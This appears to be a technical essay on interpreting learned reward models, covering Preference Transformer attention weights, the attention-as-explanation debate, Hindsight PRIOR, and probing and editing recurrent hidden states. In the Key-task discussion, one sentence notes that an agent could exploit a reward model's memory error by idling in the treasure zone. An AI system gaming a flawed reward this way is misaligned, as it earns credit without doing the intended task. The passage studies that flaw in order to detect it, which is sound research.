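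When two models differ only slightly in accuracy, more test pairs are needed first. If the models disagree on 20 of 100 test pairs, the difference in their accuracy has a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points. With 400 test pairs and the same rate of disagreement, the standard error is about 2.2 points.

If all the curves level off well below the ceiling set by the repeated judgements, more labels of the same kind will probably not help. The clips may be too short to contain the event that explains the choice, or the recorded state may leave out something the person can see in the video.

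Sometimes nobody is available to provide more labels. In LEASE, Liu and colleagues note that real projects may have fewer than a hundred, and they add to a small set by generating new segments with a learned model of the environment. The reward model labels the new pairs itself, and the method keeps only those on which its predictions are confident and several copies of the model agree. Self-generated labels are particularly risky for a model with memory. If the original labels never showed that the key matters, several copies could agree confidently on the wrong answer, and the new labels would reinforce it. *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* aims to reduce the number of labels needed by using its attention-based reward targets instead.

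## What the transformer's importance weights show

The Preference Transformer gives every timestep an importance weight, so plotting the weights beside a video shows which moments counted most in the segment score. The architecture does not guarantee that these moments explain the person's choice, and nobody seems to have tested whether they do.

### Spikes at a turn and a fall

Kim and colleagues plotted the importance weights and per-step rewards for two segments from a large AntMaze dataset. In the first, the ant reaches the goal, and its reward rises as it gets closer. The weight spikes when the ant turns right towards the goal. In the second, the ant struggles to get out of a corner and then flips over. The rewards are low, and the weight spikes at the flip. On their project page, Kim and colleagues show the weight as a coloured rim around the video, brighter at high-weight frames, and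 describe the weights as well aligned with human intent.

These plots are selected illustrations, without a quantitative test. The paper does not report how often spikes coincide with turns and falls, how often they occur when nothing happens, or whether the eight training runs put them in the same places. A three-second clip of a robot in trouble also contains many moments that would look critical in hindsight. The plots are mildly encouraging, since spikes at random moments would have been a bad sign, but they can't support a much stronger conclusion.

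*PrefMMT* offers the same kind of evidence, plotting attention over successful and failed attempts at a maze and at closing a window. Its attention values are even harder to interpret, because the model adds its rewards with equal weight and doesn't multiply them by the plotted values.

### What a weight could mean

The architecture determines only the weight's role in the segment score. If $\hat r_t$ rises by 1 and nothing else changes, the score rises by $w_t$. This holds for every Preference Transformer, including one that predicts people's choices badly.

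A weight might also seem to measure a step's causal effect on the prediction, meaning how much the score would change if the robot had done something else at that step. But a change at step $k$ can alter the rewards at step $k$ and every later step, and it can alter all the weights, because the last attention layer reads the whole segment. For a small change to the input $u_k$, the effect is

$$\frac{dS}{du_k} = \sum_{t\ge k} w_t\,\frac{\partial \hat r_t}{\partial u_k} + \sum_{t=1}^{H} \hat r_t\,\frac{\partial w_t}{\partial u_k}$$

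The weight $w_k$ itself multiplies only one term of the first sum.

A step can have a very large weight and still have no effect on the score. Suppose three steps have weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 and rewards of 1, 3 and 5, which give a score $S$ of 3. If the middle step is deleted and the other two share the weight equally, with their rewards unchanged, the score is still 3 because the middle step's reward was equal to the average. A more useful quantity to plot is $w_t(\hat r_t - S)$, which is -0.2, 0 and 0.2 for the three steps. Unlike $w_t\hat r_t$, it also stays the same when a constant is added to every reward, which is useful because that constant can't be inferred from the labels.

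The importance weights don't measure what the person attended to. The model receives one label per pair and no record of where the person looked or why they chose. It might predict the choice from a cue the person never noticed, and a moment the person watched closely might not have affected the choice.

### Why labels do not fix the weights

As in the earlier three-step example, different rewards and weights can give the same score. Take a segment with two steps. With weights of (0.5, 0.5) and rewards of (2, 4), the score is

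$$0.5\times2 + 0.5\times4 = 3$$

With weights of (0.25, 0.75) and rewards of (0, 4), it is

$$0.25\times0 + 0.75\times4 = 3$$

The label is equally consistent with both versions, even though in one the steps are equally important and in the other the second step is three times as important as the first.

The same trick works for a segment of any length. Choose any positive weights $v_t$ that add up to 1, and set

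$$\hat r'_t = \frac{w_t\,\hat r_t}{v_t}, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad \sum_t v_t\,\hat r'_t = \sum_t w_t\,\hat r_t = S(\sigma)$$

A trained network has less freedom than this, because the same network has to fit every labelled segment. Its rewards also can't always compensate for a change in the importance weights, because the weights can depend on later steps and the reward at step $t$ can't. More labels should therefore narrow the range of possible weights, but not necessarily to one answer. The learned weights may also depend on the random starting point and the optimiser.

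*Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also notes that comparisons constrain only the order of the clips, so they don't determine the per-step rewards. To address this, it trains the reward model to predict the reasons for each preference as well as the preference itself. It also penalizes rewards that are very large or change quickly. The reasons add information about the person, whereas the penalty only picks one of the solutions that the labels allow.

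Gao and colleagues argue that the Preference Transformer's attention weights are hard to interpret because the labels apply to whole trajectories. They plotted the model's rewards for a task in which a robot arm closes a box. The rewards varied more than those of a memoryless model, which were almost flat, but were far from the true reward. Training fits the rewards and weights together, so a spike in the weights may compensate for an error in the rewards.

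### Spikes that reflect earlier events

The weight at step $t$ applies to a reward computed from all the steps up to $t$, so a step can decide the outcome and still have a weight of 0 in the plot. In the loop example, suppose the model has learned the correct rewards and gives a third of the weight to each of the three treasure steps. The key-first segment then scores 1. The step in the key zone has a weight of 0, but replacing it with another step in the passage reduces all three treasure rewards, and therefore the score, to 0.

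In AntMaze, a spike at the flip could likewise reflect the stumble that caused the flip. The segments run at about 33 steps per second, so a stumble half a second earlier would be about 17 steps before the spike.

Attention rollout is a common attempt to trace weights back through the layers. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, gives the formula: average each layer's attention matrix $A$ with the identity matrix, then multiply the results together. For one causal layer and one token per timestep, the traced weight of step $k$ is

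$$\omega_k = \sum_{t\ge k} w_t\cdot\tfrac12\big(A_{tk} + \mathbf 1[t=k]\big)$$

In the earlier attention example, nearly all of the treasure steps' attention went to the key zone, so rollout raises the key's weight from 0 to 0.490. This is clearly better, but rollout assumes that each step keeps half of its own information and takes the other half from the steps it attends to, in proportion to its attention. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) identifies proportional mixing as the basis of the method. Rollout leaves out the feed-forward network, which combines the key with the treasure in this example. Relevance propagation, the other standard method in the survey, passes through this network and keeps total relevance constant from layer to layer.

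### The debate over attention as explanation

Language researchers had much the same argument in 2019 about networks with a similar structure. In these networks, an LSTM read a text in both directions and produced a hidden state for each word, and an attention layer averaged the hidden states with weights that added up to 1. Many papers presented those weights as showing which words were responsible for the output.

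Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, compared an LSTM's attention weights with two measures of a word's importance, the gradient of the output and the change in output when the word is left out. On film reviews, the rank correlation (1 for identical orderings, 0 for unrelated ones) was about 0.37 with the gradient measure and 0.30 with the leave-one-out measure. When they replaced the LSTM with an encoder that processed each word separately, the gradient correlation rose to about 0.65. They suspect that the LSTM causes the low correlations because a hidden state may contain information from every word in the text. The Preference Transformer's causal layer mixes information across steps in a similar way, though only from the past.

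They then changed the weights of trained models while keeping everything else fixed. Shuffling the weights often barely affected the output, and they could also find very different weights that left it almost unchanged. For one negative review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the altered ones "was", but the model's output was 0.01 both times. Detecting diabetes in hospital records was an exception. A few words in those records reveal the answer, and changing the weights in positive cases did change the prediction.

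In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) found the correlation results convincing but objected to the altered weights, because the trained model would not have produced them itself and searching for them separately for each text allows a great deal of freedom. They also argued that a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one false.

In their own, stricter test, they trained a complete second network to match the first one's predictions while using different attention weights. This often worked, although the second network's weights were less extreme than the ones found text by text. They then gave several sets of weights to a simple network that processed each word in isolation, and measured how well it classified the texts. The F1 scores below run from 0 to 1 and penalise both missed cases and false alarms.

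| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Second network with different attention | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped on every dataset, so they contained information about which words mattered. The alternative weights were much less useful on every dataset except anaemia, even though the second network's predictions were about as accurate as the first one's. Wiegreffe and Pinter also found that an LSTM with equal weights did almost as well as one with learned weights on two news datasets, so the learned weights can't explain much about the model's predictions there.

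The objection to artificially altering weights after training is weaker for the Preference Transformer, because the two-step example uses different rewards and weights that training itself could produce. But the table is a reason not to conclude that non-unique weights must be meaningless. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a person, from a faithful one, which identifies what the model used. The AntMaze plots show that the weights can be plausible.

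Later work has mostly argued against reading raw weights as faithful explanations. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why anyone who wants faithful importance scores should prefer attention to saliency methods, which are designed to provide them. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) tested whether showing people attention increased their trust in a model and reliance on it, using only tasks where attention correlates with other importance measures. They concluded from these human studies that attention was unsuitable as an explanation even for those tasks. A review, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), describes early experiments in which removing the heads with the highest average attention did not necessarily do the most damage.

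Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, agree that simply averaging attention weights across heads is unreliable. They instead learn how much to rely on each head by removing parts of the text and measuring the effect. The resulting scores were about as good as those from methods that need many removals for every text, and required much less computation. Attention can therefore be informative when it is calibrated against interventions like these, but nobody seems to have tried this with a Preference Transformer.

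*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (July 2026) described the debate as still contested and noted that most of the original evidence came from text classifiers. The closest evidence on reward models comes from *reward-lens* (2026), which studies models that score text. It compares how much each component adds to the final score with how much corrupting that component changes the score. In one model's helpfulness judgements, the feed-forward part of the last layer made the largest contribution, 5.60, but corrupting it had almost no effect. Corrupting the feed-forward part of the first layer changed the score by 30.31, though its direct contribution was unremarkable. The comparison covered layers rather than timesteps and used only one pair of answers for each quality judged. Still, it is a clear case in which a component's exact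 contribution to the score was a poor guide to its causal effect.

### Hindsight PRIOR: borrowing attention from a world model

*Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* derives importance from a world model, a transformer trained without preference labels to predict the next state. A step's importance $\alpha_t$ is the attention it gets when the world model predicts the segment's final state. The idea is that the steps that best predict what follows also summarise the segment, and that people attend to such steps when they judge.

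A separate memoryless network produces the rewards. If its rewards for a segment add up to $\hat G$, each step gets the target $\alpha_t\hat G$, and the training loss is

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{preference}} + \lambda\cdot\frac1H\sum_{t=1}^{H}\big(\hat r_t - \alpha_t\hat G\big)^2$$

If the total is 8 and the importances are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, the targets are 1.6, 1.6 and 4.8. A drawback is that every target has the same sign as the total. If a robot stumbles in an otherwise good segment and the stumble is highly predictive of what follows, the stumble's target is a large positive reward, which the preference loss then has to counteract.

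The method did well in experiments on six robot-arm tasks from MetaWorld and three locomotion tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite (DMC), with five runs each. The agents learned online, and the baselines were four methods without this use of attention. The reported gains are 20% on MetaWorld and 15% on DMC. They match the method's lead over the average of the four baselines:

| Tasks | Hindsight PRIOR | Baselines, range | Baselines, average | Gain over average | Gain over best |
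|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaWorld | 0.66 | 0.53 to 0.56 | 0.55 | 20% | 18% |
| DMC | 0.59 | 0.48 to 0.55 | 0.51 | 15% | 7% |

The scores average an agent's performance over all of training, relative to an agent trained on the true reward, so they reflect learning speed as well as final performance. On MetaWorld, the method reached a success rate of at least 80% with as few as half the labels. On a door-opening task, for example, it reached 100% after about 350,000 steps instead of 550,000, with labels arriving at regular intervals during training. On a window-opening task, it did better with 20% of the labels wrong than PEBBLE, the baseline it builds on, did with none wrong.

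These results do not show that the importances match human attention, because the labels came from a scripted teacher that compared total task rewards. The importances also do not depend on what the teacher prefers. If the teacher started preferring failures, the world model would assign the same importances to the same segments.

The extra loss could help for other reasons, such as stabilising a reward network trained on few labels, so the researchers ran two controls. Giving every step an equal target worked about as well as PEBBLE and sometimes slightly better, so the gain seems to depend on unequal targets. An auxiliary loss that trained the reward network on the environment's behaviour in another way also helped, but less. Shuffling the same importances among the steps would test more directly whether it matters which steps get the high values. When the researchers made $\lambda$ so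 large that the preference labels had little effect, the agent learned nothing useful.

The paper acknowledges that the states people find important may differ from those the world model attends to, and it leaves the comparison with human attention to future work. It again inspects the weights by eye. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, for instance, the world model attended to the point from which the character jumped.

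An earlier version of the method, described in *Symbol Guided Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (Verma and Metcalf, 2022), used the labels more directly. It combined attention from a prediction model with gradients from a second model that predicted the teacher's preference. On an eight-by-eight grid, it recovered a suitable reward from 40 scripted comparisons, while PEBBLE needed 96. Because the method used attention and gradients together, the result doesn't show how much the attention contributed.

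Researchers continue to use attention to assign credit to individual steps. *AttnSR*, published in November 2026, traces how a language-model agent's later decisions attend to its earlier ones and rewards the earlier steps based on that attention. It scales the rewards by how reliable the attention signal seems, a precaution that Hindsight PRIOR lacks.

### How to test the weights

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested importance weights over timesteps in a reward model trained on preferences, though several have developed parts of such a test for other purposes. The following procedure uses held-out segments and does not require training an agent.

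1. Check that the weights do something. Train the same model with every weight fixed at $1/H$. If it predicts held-out choices equally well, there is little reason to interpret the learned weights.
2. Train another copy on labels from a scripted teacher that compares plain sums. For that teacher, no step counts for more than its reward. If the weights still spike at turns and falls, such spikes don't require a person who cares especially about those moments. Kim and colleagues trained models on scripted labels, but the weights they discuss come from human ones.
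3. Replace the ten highest-weight steps in each 100-step segment and measure the change in score. Then do the same for ten random steps, many times over. High-weight steps tend to be neighbours, so the random steps should come in runs of the same length. If the two changes are similar, the weights are a poor guide to causal effect.
4. Repeat this for at least five random seeds, and compare where the spikes fall. If models with the same accuracy put them in different places, the spikes say more about the training run than about the labels.
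5. Ask the people who gave the labels to mark the moments that decided each choice, before they see any weights, and compare the marks with the weights.

In the third step, a crude replacement can make the robot jump from one place to another. Such jumps don't appear in the model's training data, and the score may change for that reason alone. Random replacements create jumps too, which is one reason to include them, but realistic edits are better. *PRIMT* (2025) uses a language model to make small changes to a preferred trajectory, such as adding a brief hesitation before the robot grasps a cube, while leaving the other steps unchanged. It trains the reward model on the edited trajectories, but they would work equally well in this test. Deleting steps is simpler, but it shortens the segment and changes the position of everything that follows.

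Making changes in both directions is also worthwhile. For reward models that score text, *RewardExplainer* (2026) adds a proposed cause to an answer and removes it, checking each time whether the reward changes as expected. The equivalent for a robot would be to add a stumble to a good segment and remove one from a bad segment.

Replacing steps one at a time can miss an event that depends on two of them. Shapley values account for this by averaging a step's effect over every combination of the other steps. *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) uses them to divide a text's reward among its words, and notes that the exact calculation takes $2^k$ evaluations for $k$ words. This is infeasible for 100 timesteps, but grouping them into ten blocks of ten reduces the number to 1,024. In the loop example, the key and the treasure would share the credit, which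 is more accurate than a plot that shows no importance at the key.

*Tell me why* (2024) provides a format that could be used to compare the transformer's importance weights with people's judgements. After choosing between two segments, the person marks each timestep as essential to the decision or not. The method then trains the reward model so that its gradient-based explanations agree with the marks. A test of the weights would have to keep the marks out of training, because otherwise agreement would show only that the training worked.

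A person might mark 10 of 100 steps that together hold 35% of the weight. If the weights were unrelated to the marks, their expected share would be about 10%. One can see how often chance would give 35% by sliding the weight curve along the segment, wrapping it round at the end, and recalculating the share at each of the other 99 positions. This moves the spikes but keeps their shape. People react late, so a match within half a second, or about 17 steps, should probably count, as long as the shifted curves get the same allowance. Comparing two people's marks on the same segments would show how much agreement is realistic. A simple signal, such as a sudden change in the robot's speed, should be tested the same way, since anyone watching would notice a fall and almost any model could detect one.

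Marks also capture only what people remember or can put into words. Eye tracking would record where they looked, but a person can look at something without it affecting their choice. Editing a moment in the video and asking the person to choose again can show whether that moment mattered to them. Showing the same edited pairs to the model would reveal whether the changes that alter its prediction also alter the person's choice, which is more useful to know than whether two curves peak in the same place.

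## What a recurrent model's hidden state shows

In the loop example, the step in the key zone can have an importance weight of 0 even though fetching the key decides the score. Unlike the weight, a recurrent model's hidden state can show what information the model has kept from earlier steps. If the model has learned the rule, its hidden state in the passage should depend on whether the agent already has the key, even though the agent's position and the reward are the same either way.

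Early and colleagues interpreted the hidden states of their LSTM reward models directly from plots, which worked well on small synthetic tasks. Interpreting a larger model trained on human choices requires a different method that combines simple classifiers with edits to the hidden state.

### Plotting a memory of two numbers

Because the hidden state had only two entries, every hidden state was a point on a flat plot. Early and colleagues coloured the points by the true task variables, which they knew from the simulator. The LSTM with the skip connection gave the clearest plots:

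- In Key, the states with the key and the states without it formed separate regions.
- In Timer, the states lay along a curve in order of time, with few points around step 50, when the treasure switches from costing the agent to paying it.
- In Moving, the states captured time and also the treasure's change of direction.
- In Lunar Lander, a sparse gap separated the states before and after the craft had spent 50 steps on the pad.

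The Key plot also split by the agent's horizontal position, which reflected the two places where an episode can start. The reward doesn't depend on the starting place, and the skip connection already supplies the current position. A hidden state can therefore contain information that isn't needed to predict the reward. Someone who didn't know about the two starting places could easily have misread the split.

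A plot of this kind shows which states occur, but not whether the memory changes at the right moment and for the right reason. To check this, Early and colleagues wrote routes by hand, which they call probe trajectories, and followed the hidden state along each one. In Charger, the charge rises by 0.02 for each step in the charging zone, up to a maximum of 1, and each treasure step pays the current charge. If the agent has $N$ steps to divide between the two zones and charges for $n$ of them, it earns

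$$0.02\,n\,(N-n)$$

as long as $n$ is at most 50. With 90 steps, the best choice is to charge for 45, which earns 40.5. One route charged to a sufficient level and then stayed in the treasure zone, another went on charging after reaching the maximum, and a more difficult one moved in and out of the charging zone.

The charge could be recovered from the hidden state along these routes, and the hidden state tracked the agent's movements in and out of the zone. The plots also showed a turning point between charging too little and too much, though its position varied somewhat with where the agent started. The learned reward in the treasure zone rose with the charge, as it should. These results show that the model had learned how the charge changes, at least on the routes tested.

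In the most useful probe trajectory for Key, the agent entered the treasure zone without the key and stayed there until the end of the episode. The hidden state mistakenly drifted from the region for "in the treasure zone without the key" into the region for "in the treasure zone with the key". Early and colleagues suspect that their training data caused this error. They had deliberately included many trajectories that reached the treasure with the key, but probably very few that stayed there long without it, so time in the treasure zone would have been a good clue that the agent had the key. An agent could exploit the error by waiting in the zone, even though the model's average reward error was tiny and the two regions looked cleanly separated.

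The conditions for making these plots were unusually favourable. The researchers had written the tasks, so they knew which hidden variables to look for and that two numbers were enough to represent them. They also plotted only the best of ten training runs, which they chose by comparing the learned rewards with the true ones. With human labels, the true rewards and the relevant variables are both unknown. The plots therefore show that an LSTM can learn a hidden state that people can interpret, but not how often this happens.

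### Whether a transformer has anything comparable

Early and colleagues considered transformers but rejected them as "an unnatural fit". They argued that a transformer has no direct counterpart to a hidden state carried forward in time, and instead passes information between steps. This accurately describes the Preference Transformer with one causal layer, which has no small memory to plot or pass to the agent.

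The argument has not held up well as a prediction about performance. A year later, the transformer of Kim and colleagues beat the LSTM on nine of twelve datasets with human labels. That comparison has serious weaknesses, but nothing in it suggests that the transformer did worse for lacking a carried state. The transformer's embedding $x_t$ can draw on everything up to step $t$, so it could represent the key just as a hidden state does.

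The best evidence that the two architectures can represent the same things comes from Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*. They trained transformers, LSTMs, GRUs and plain recurrent networks to predict the next symbol in sequences generated by a hidden process. An ideal predictor would update a belief about the process after every symbol, much as someone watching the loop might update the probability that the agent has the key. A single linear map from each trained network's internal vectors recovered these beliefs, while untrained networks gave poor fits. The similarities between pairs of recovered beliefs matched the true ones almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.99 for both transformers and LSTMs.

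A transformer can therefore recompute at each position the same summary that an LSTM carries forward. But preference labels provide far less information than a correct answer at every step, so a reward model may learn a much less complete summary. Good performance also doesn't guarantee that a model represents its summary linearly. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) mentions a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves its task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly.

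### Why a single unit has no fixed meaning

With two hidden units, it is tempting to call one of them the "key unit". But the order of the units is arbitrary. Let $P$ be a matrix that reorders them, and change every set of weights in the recurrent network, and the head's weights $V$ on the hidden state, as follows:

$$W' = PW,\qquad U' = PUP^{\top},\qquad b' = Pb,\qquad V' = VP^{\top}$$

The gates work entry by entry, so the reordered network's hidden state is always $Ph_t$, and every reward is the same as before. Flipping a unit's sign and compensating in the weights also leaves the rewards unchanged, because $\tanh(-a)=-\tanh(a)$. Two units have two possible orders and four combinations of signs, which makes eight networks with identical rewards. Their plots differ only by quarter turns and reflections. For 256 units, there are about $10^{507}$ possible orders, before counting signs.

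Networks can also solve the same task in such different ways that relabelling cannot turn one solution into the other. In *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2026) studied linear recurrent networks that have to reproduce a number after a delay. When they favoured small weights, the network held the number in one slowly fading direction, whereas when they favoured low activity, it passed the number through a chain of different directions and amplified it shortly before the answer was due.

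In the second kind of solution, the directions in which the hidden state varied most were not those that affected the output most. Researchers often plot a large hidden state along its two directions of greatest variation, which could miss the memory entirely. A classifier trained on states 10 steps after the key might also fail 50 steps after it, because the information has moved within the hidden state.

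It is less clear how much ordinary training runs differ. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) found that networks trained on the same task can reach qualitatively different solutions, depending on their initial weights. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) found that the geometry of hidden states varied considerably with the architecture and activation function, but that the pattern of fixed points (states in which the network can come to rest) varied much less. By contrast, *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes a bias toward simple solutions that can be strong enough to make different networks converge on effectively the same one.

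All of this work used tasks from neuroscience rather than reward learning. The safest approach is to compare several training runs, as *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) also recommends, and check whether the same facts can be read from the hidden state in each run and affect the reward in the same way.

### Training probes on a larger model

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a chosen variable from a network's internal vectors. Nobody seems to have published a probing study of a recurrent reward model trained on preferences over behaviour. The most useful template for one is *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025), which examines an LSTM-based agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. This agent chooses actions rather than scoring behaviour,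 but probing should work on a reward model too.

The first step is to list candidate variables before looking at any hidden states. For AntMaze, these might be whether the robot has fallen earlier in the segment and how many steps it has spent heading away from the goal. For the backflip task, the obvious candidate is the number of rotations so far. Each variable must be calculable from the recorded episode, but not from the current step alone.

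The variable also has to be distinguishable from the reward. Inside the treasure zone, the reward is 1 exactly when the agent has the key, so a probe could succeed there by reading the reward. In the passage, the reward is 0 with or without the key, so it is a much better place to test. One of the 40 test processes in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) has a similar problem. Its beliefs and next-symbol predictions are linearly equivalent, so a linear probe can't show which of them a model represents.

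Next, freeze the reward model and fit the probe, which for a yes-or-no variable is

$$q_t = \operatorname{sigmoid}(u\cdot h_t + b)$$

Here $q_t$ is the predicted probability that the variable is true, and $u$ is the direction in which the hidden state encodes it. An LSTM needs a second probe for its cell memory. Splitting the data by episode avoids putting nearly identical neighbouring steps in both the training and test sets, as a random split would. Bush and colleagues trained on 3,000 episodes, tested on 1,000 others, and repeated each fit with five random seeds. Their smallest probes had only 160 weights, which limited their capacity to compute the variable themselves instead of reading it from the hidden state.

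### Control labels and other baselines

A probe's high score means little without controls. The simplest control is a probe that receives the raw state and action instead of the hidden state. In Sokoban, probes on the agent's memory did far better than this baseline.

A second control is an untrained copy of the network. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026), Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt found that a linear probe could read two hidden coordinates almost perfectly from a random network about 100 units wide. This problem is likely to be worse for recurrent models, since Wang and colleagues' untrained GRUs could hold one bit for 128 steps. A probe might therefore read the key from an untrained GRU, so only higher accuracy on the trained one counts as evidence of learning.

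Kutluozen and colleagues also suggest reversing the prediction to see how much of the network's variation the variable explains. In their simulation, the reverse $R^2$ was about 0.2 for the random network and 0.99 for a network trained with strong weight decay. A low value for a reward model wouldn't rule out a memory of the key, since the hidden state may hold many other things, but it would show that the key explains little of the variation in the plot. They also propose a second useful check, which is to test the probe under changed conditions, such as in a different maze.

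Probes on language reward models show why a baseline is useful. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, froze transformer reward models and trained linear classifiers to predict six qualities of an answer, including correctness and harmlessness. On the easier version of the test, classifiers trained on the best 8-billion-parameter reward model averaged 79.6% accuracy. Those trained on LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general language model included as a baseline, reached 75.2%, so most of what the probes found was probably present before reward training.

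Probes need a separate control for elapsed time. If 10% of agents have the key at step 10 and 90% have it at step 90, a probe that uses only the time would be 90% accurate at these two steps. Training a control probe on true labels shuffled among episodes at the same timestep can detect this. Shuffling keeps the percentages at each step the same, so a probe that uses only the time does equally well on the shuffled labels. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this control for language models because its label was more common early in a chain of reasoning. All 50 of its main probes beat the control.

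The real probe's selectivity is its margin over the control probe, an idea from *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019). The controls in that paper assigned random labels to words. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that such a control can be trivial, since the best way to solve it is pure memorisation. Shuffling labels within a timestep is less open to this objection because it keeps the real labels and their frequencies.

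*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) shows how misleading an evaluator's measured accuracy can be without controls. In an earlier version of the study, a small evaluator that read a language model's hidden states picked the human-preferred reply 95.2% of the time. But the test always presented the preferred reply first, and the evaluator had learned to favour the first reply. When both orders were scored, its accuracy was about 65%.

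### Editing the memory

Even a well-controlled probe shows only that the hidden state contains the information. To find out whether the reward depends on it, change the information and see whether the reward changes as predicted. The smallest edit that reverses the probe's answer is

$$h_t' = h_t - \frac{2\,(u\cdot h_t+b)}{\lVert u\rVert^2}\,u$$

which turns a predicted probability of $q_t$ into $1-q_t$. A GRU has only this one vector to edit. In an LSTM, it is better to edit the cell memory with its own probe and recompute the hidden state from it, because an edit to the hidden state alone may leave the stored fact intact.

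The hand-built cell for the loop example gives precise predictions about the effect of editing the memory. Setting the memory to "has the key" at the start of the treasure-first segment should raise the reward at each of the three treasure steps from 0 to 1 and leave all other rewards at 0. This would raise the segment's score to 3 and lower the probability that the key-first segment wins from 0.953 to 0.5. Removing the key from memory in the passage during the key-first segment should reduce all later treasure rewards in that segment to 0.

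This test also shows whether the model has learned the shortcut of rewarding every step at which the agent has the key, because the edit would then raise the reward on the return path too.

Random edits of the same size are a necessary comparison, since any large change might disturb the reward. Bush and colleagues added their probes' directions to the Sokoban agent's cell memory to make it take a longer route. In the last layer, this worked in 98.8% of attempts when the target was the agent's own path and 80.6% when it was a box's path. Random directions worked in 27.8% and 4.1%, respectively. Probes could read the plan about equally well from every layer, but the success rate for boxes was only 56.2% in the first layer, so probe accuracy is a poor guide to how much effect an edit will have. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*,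 likewise report a plan in a recurrent network that causally affects its actions and predicts them about 50 steps ahead.

A recurrent model may still hold a memory in its hidden state when linear edits fail to change it. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues trained GRUs to repeat up to nine symbols. The smallest networks stored each symbol at a different magnitude, so several symbols shared the same directions. Linear edits failed completely in networks with 48 or 64 units, but edits designed for storage by magnitude succeeded 83% and 87% of the time, respectively. With 1,024 units, linear edits worked every time.

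It is therefore worth trying a swap of complete memories between two episodes in which the agent is at the same position at the same timestep, once with the key and once without. This edit makes no assumption about how the memory encodes the key. If the swap changes the later rewards as predicted but the linear edit does not, the model probably stores the key nonlinearly. If neither has any effect, the reward probably doesn't depend on the key. Because the swap also exchanges everything else in memory, it needs to be compared with a control swap between two episodes that both have the key.

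### The same test for a transformer

For a Preference Transformer, the probe's input is the embedding $x_t$ instead of the hidden state. The variables, episodes and controls can stay the same. Both vectors should have the same width, because a probe with more inputs can fit a pattern more easily.

Editing needs more care. The Preference Transformer's reward is a linear function of $x_t$, so if $v$ is the vector of reward weights, adding $\alpha u$ to the embedding changes the reward by

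$$\alpha\,(v\cdot u)$$

at every step, in the passage as much as in the treasure zone. Such an edit can't test whether the model rewards the key and the treasure only in combination, because the feed-forward network has already combined them. The edit has to come earlier, at the output of the causal attention, with a probe trained at that point.

| | LSTM or GRU | Preference Transformer with one causal layer |
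|---|---|---|
| Vector to probe for memory | hidden state, and cell memory in an LSTM | embedding $x_t$ |
| Place to edit | the memory, after one step | the attention output, before the feed-forward network |
| How long one edit lasts | until the network overwrites it or it fades | one step |
| Edit needed to add the key for three treasure steps | one, before the first treasure step | three, one at each treasure step |

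*reward-lens* provides probes and tools for swapping internal activations in text models, which could be a starting point. With the Preference Transformer, it is best to compare the per-step rewards before the segment scores, because an edit can also change the importance weights.

Each architecture then has two results, the probe's selectivity and how much more often the probe's edits produce the predicted reward than random edits do. Both should be averaged over at least five training runs, including any that failed to learn a readable code. If the two models do equally well, the LSTM's carried state is still convenient for an agent that needs a memory, but it is no longer evidence that the LSTM represents the task better. If only one model passes, a useful first check is whether both predict held-out choices equally well, since a model that never learned the rule has no memory of the key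 for the probe to find.
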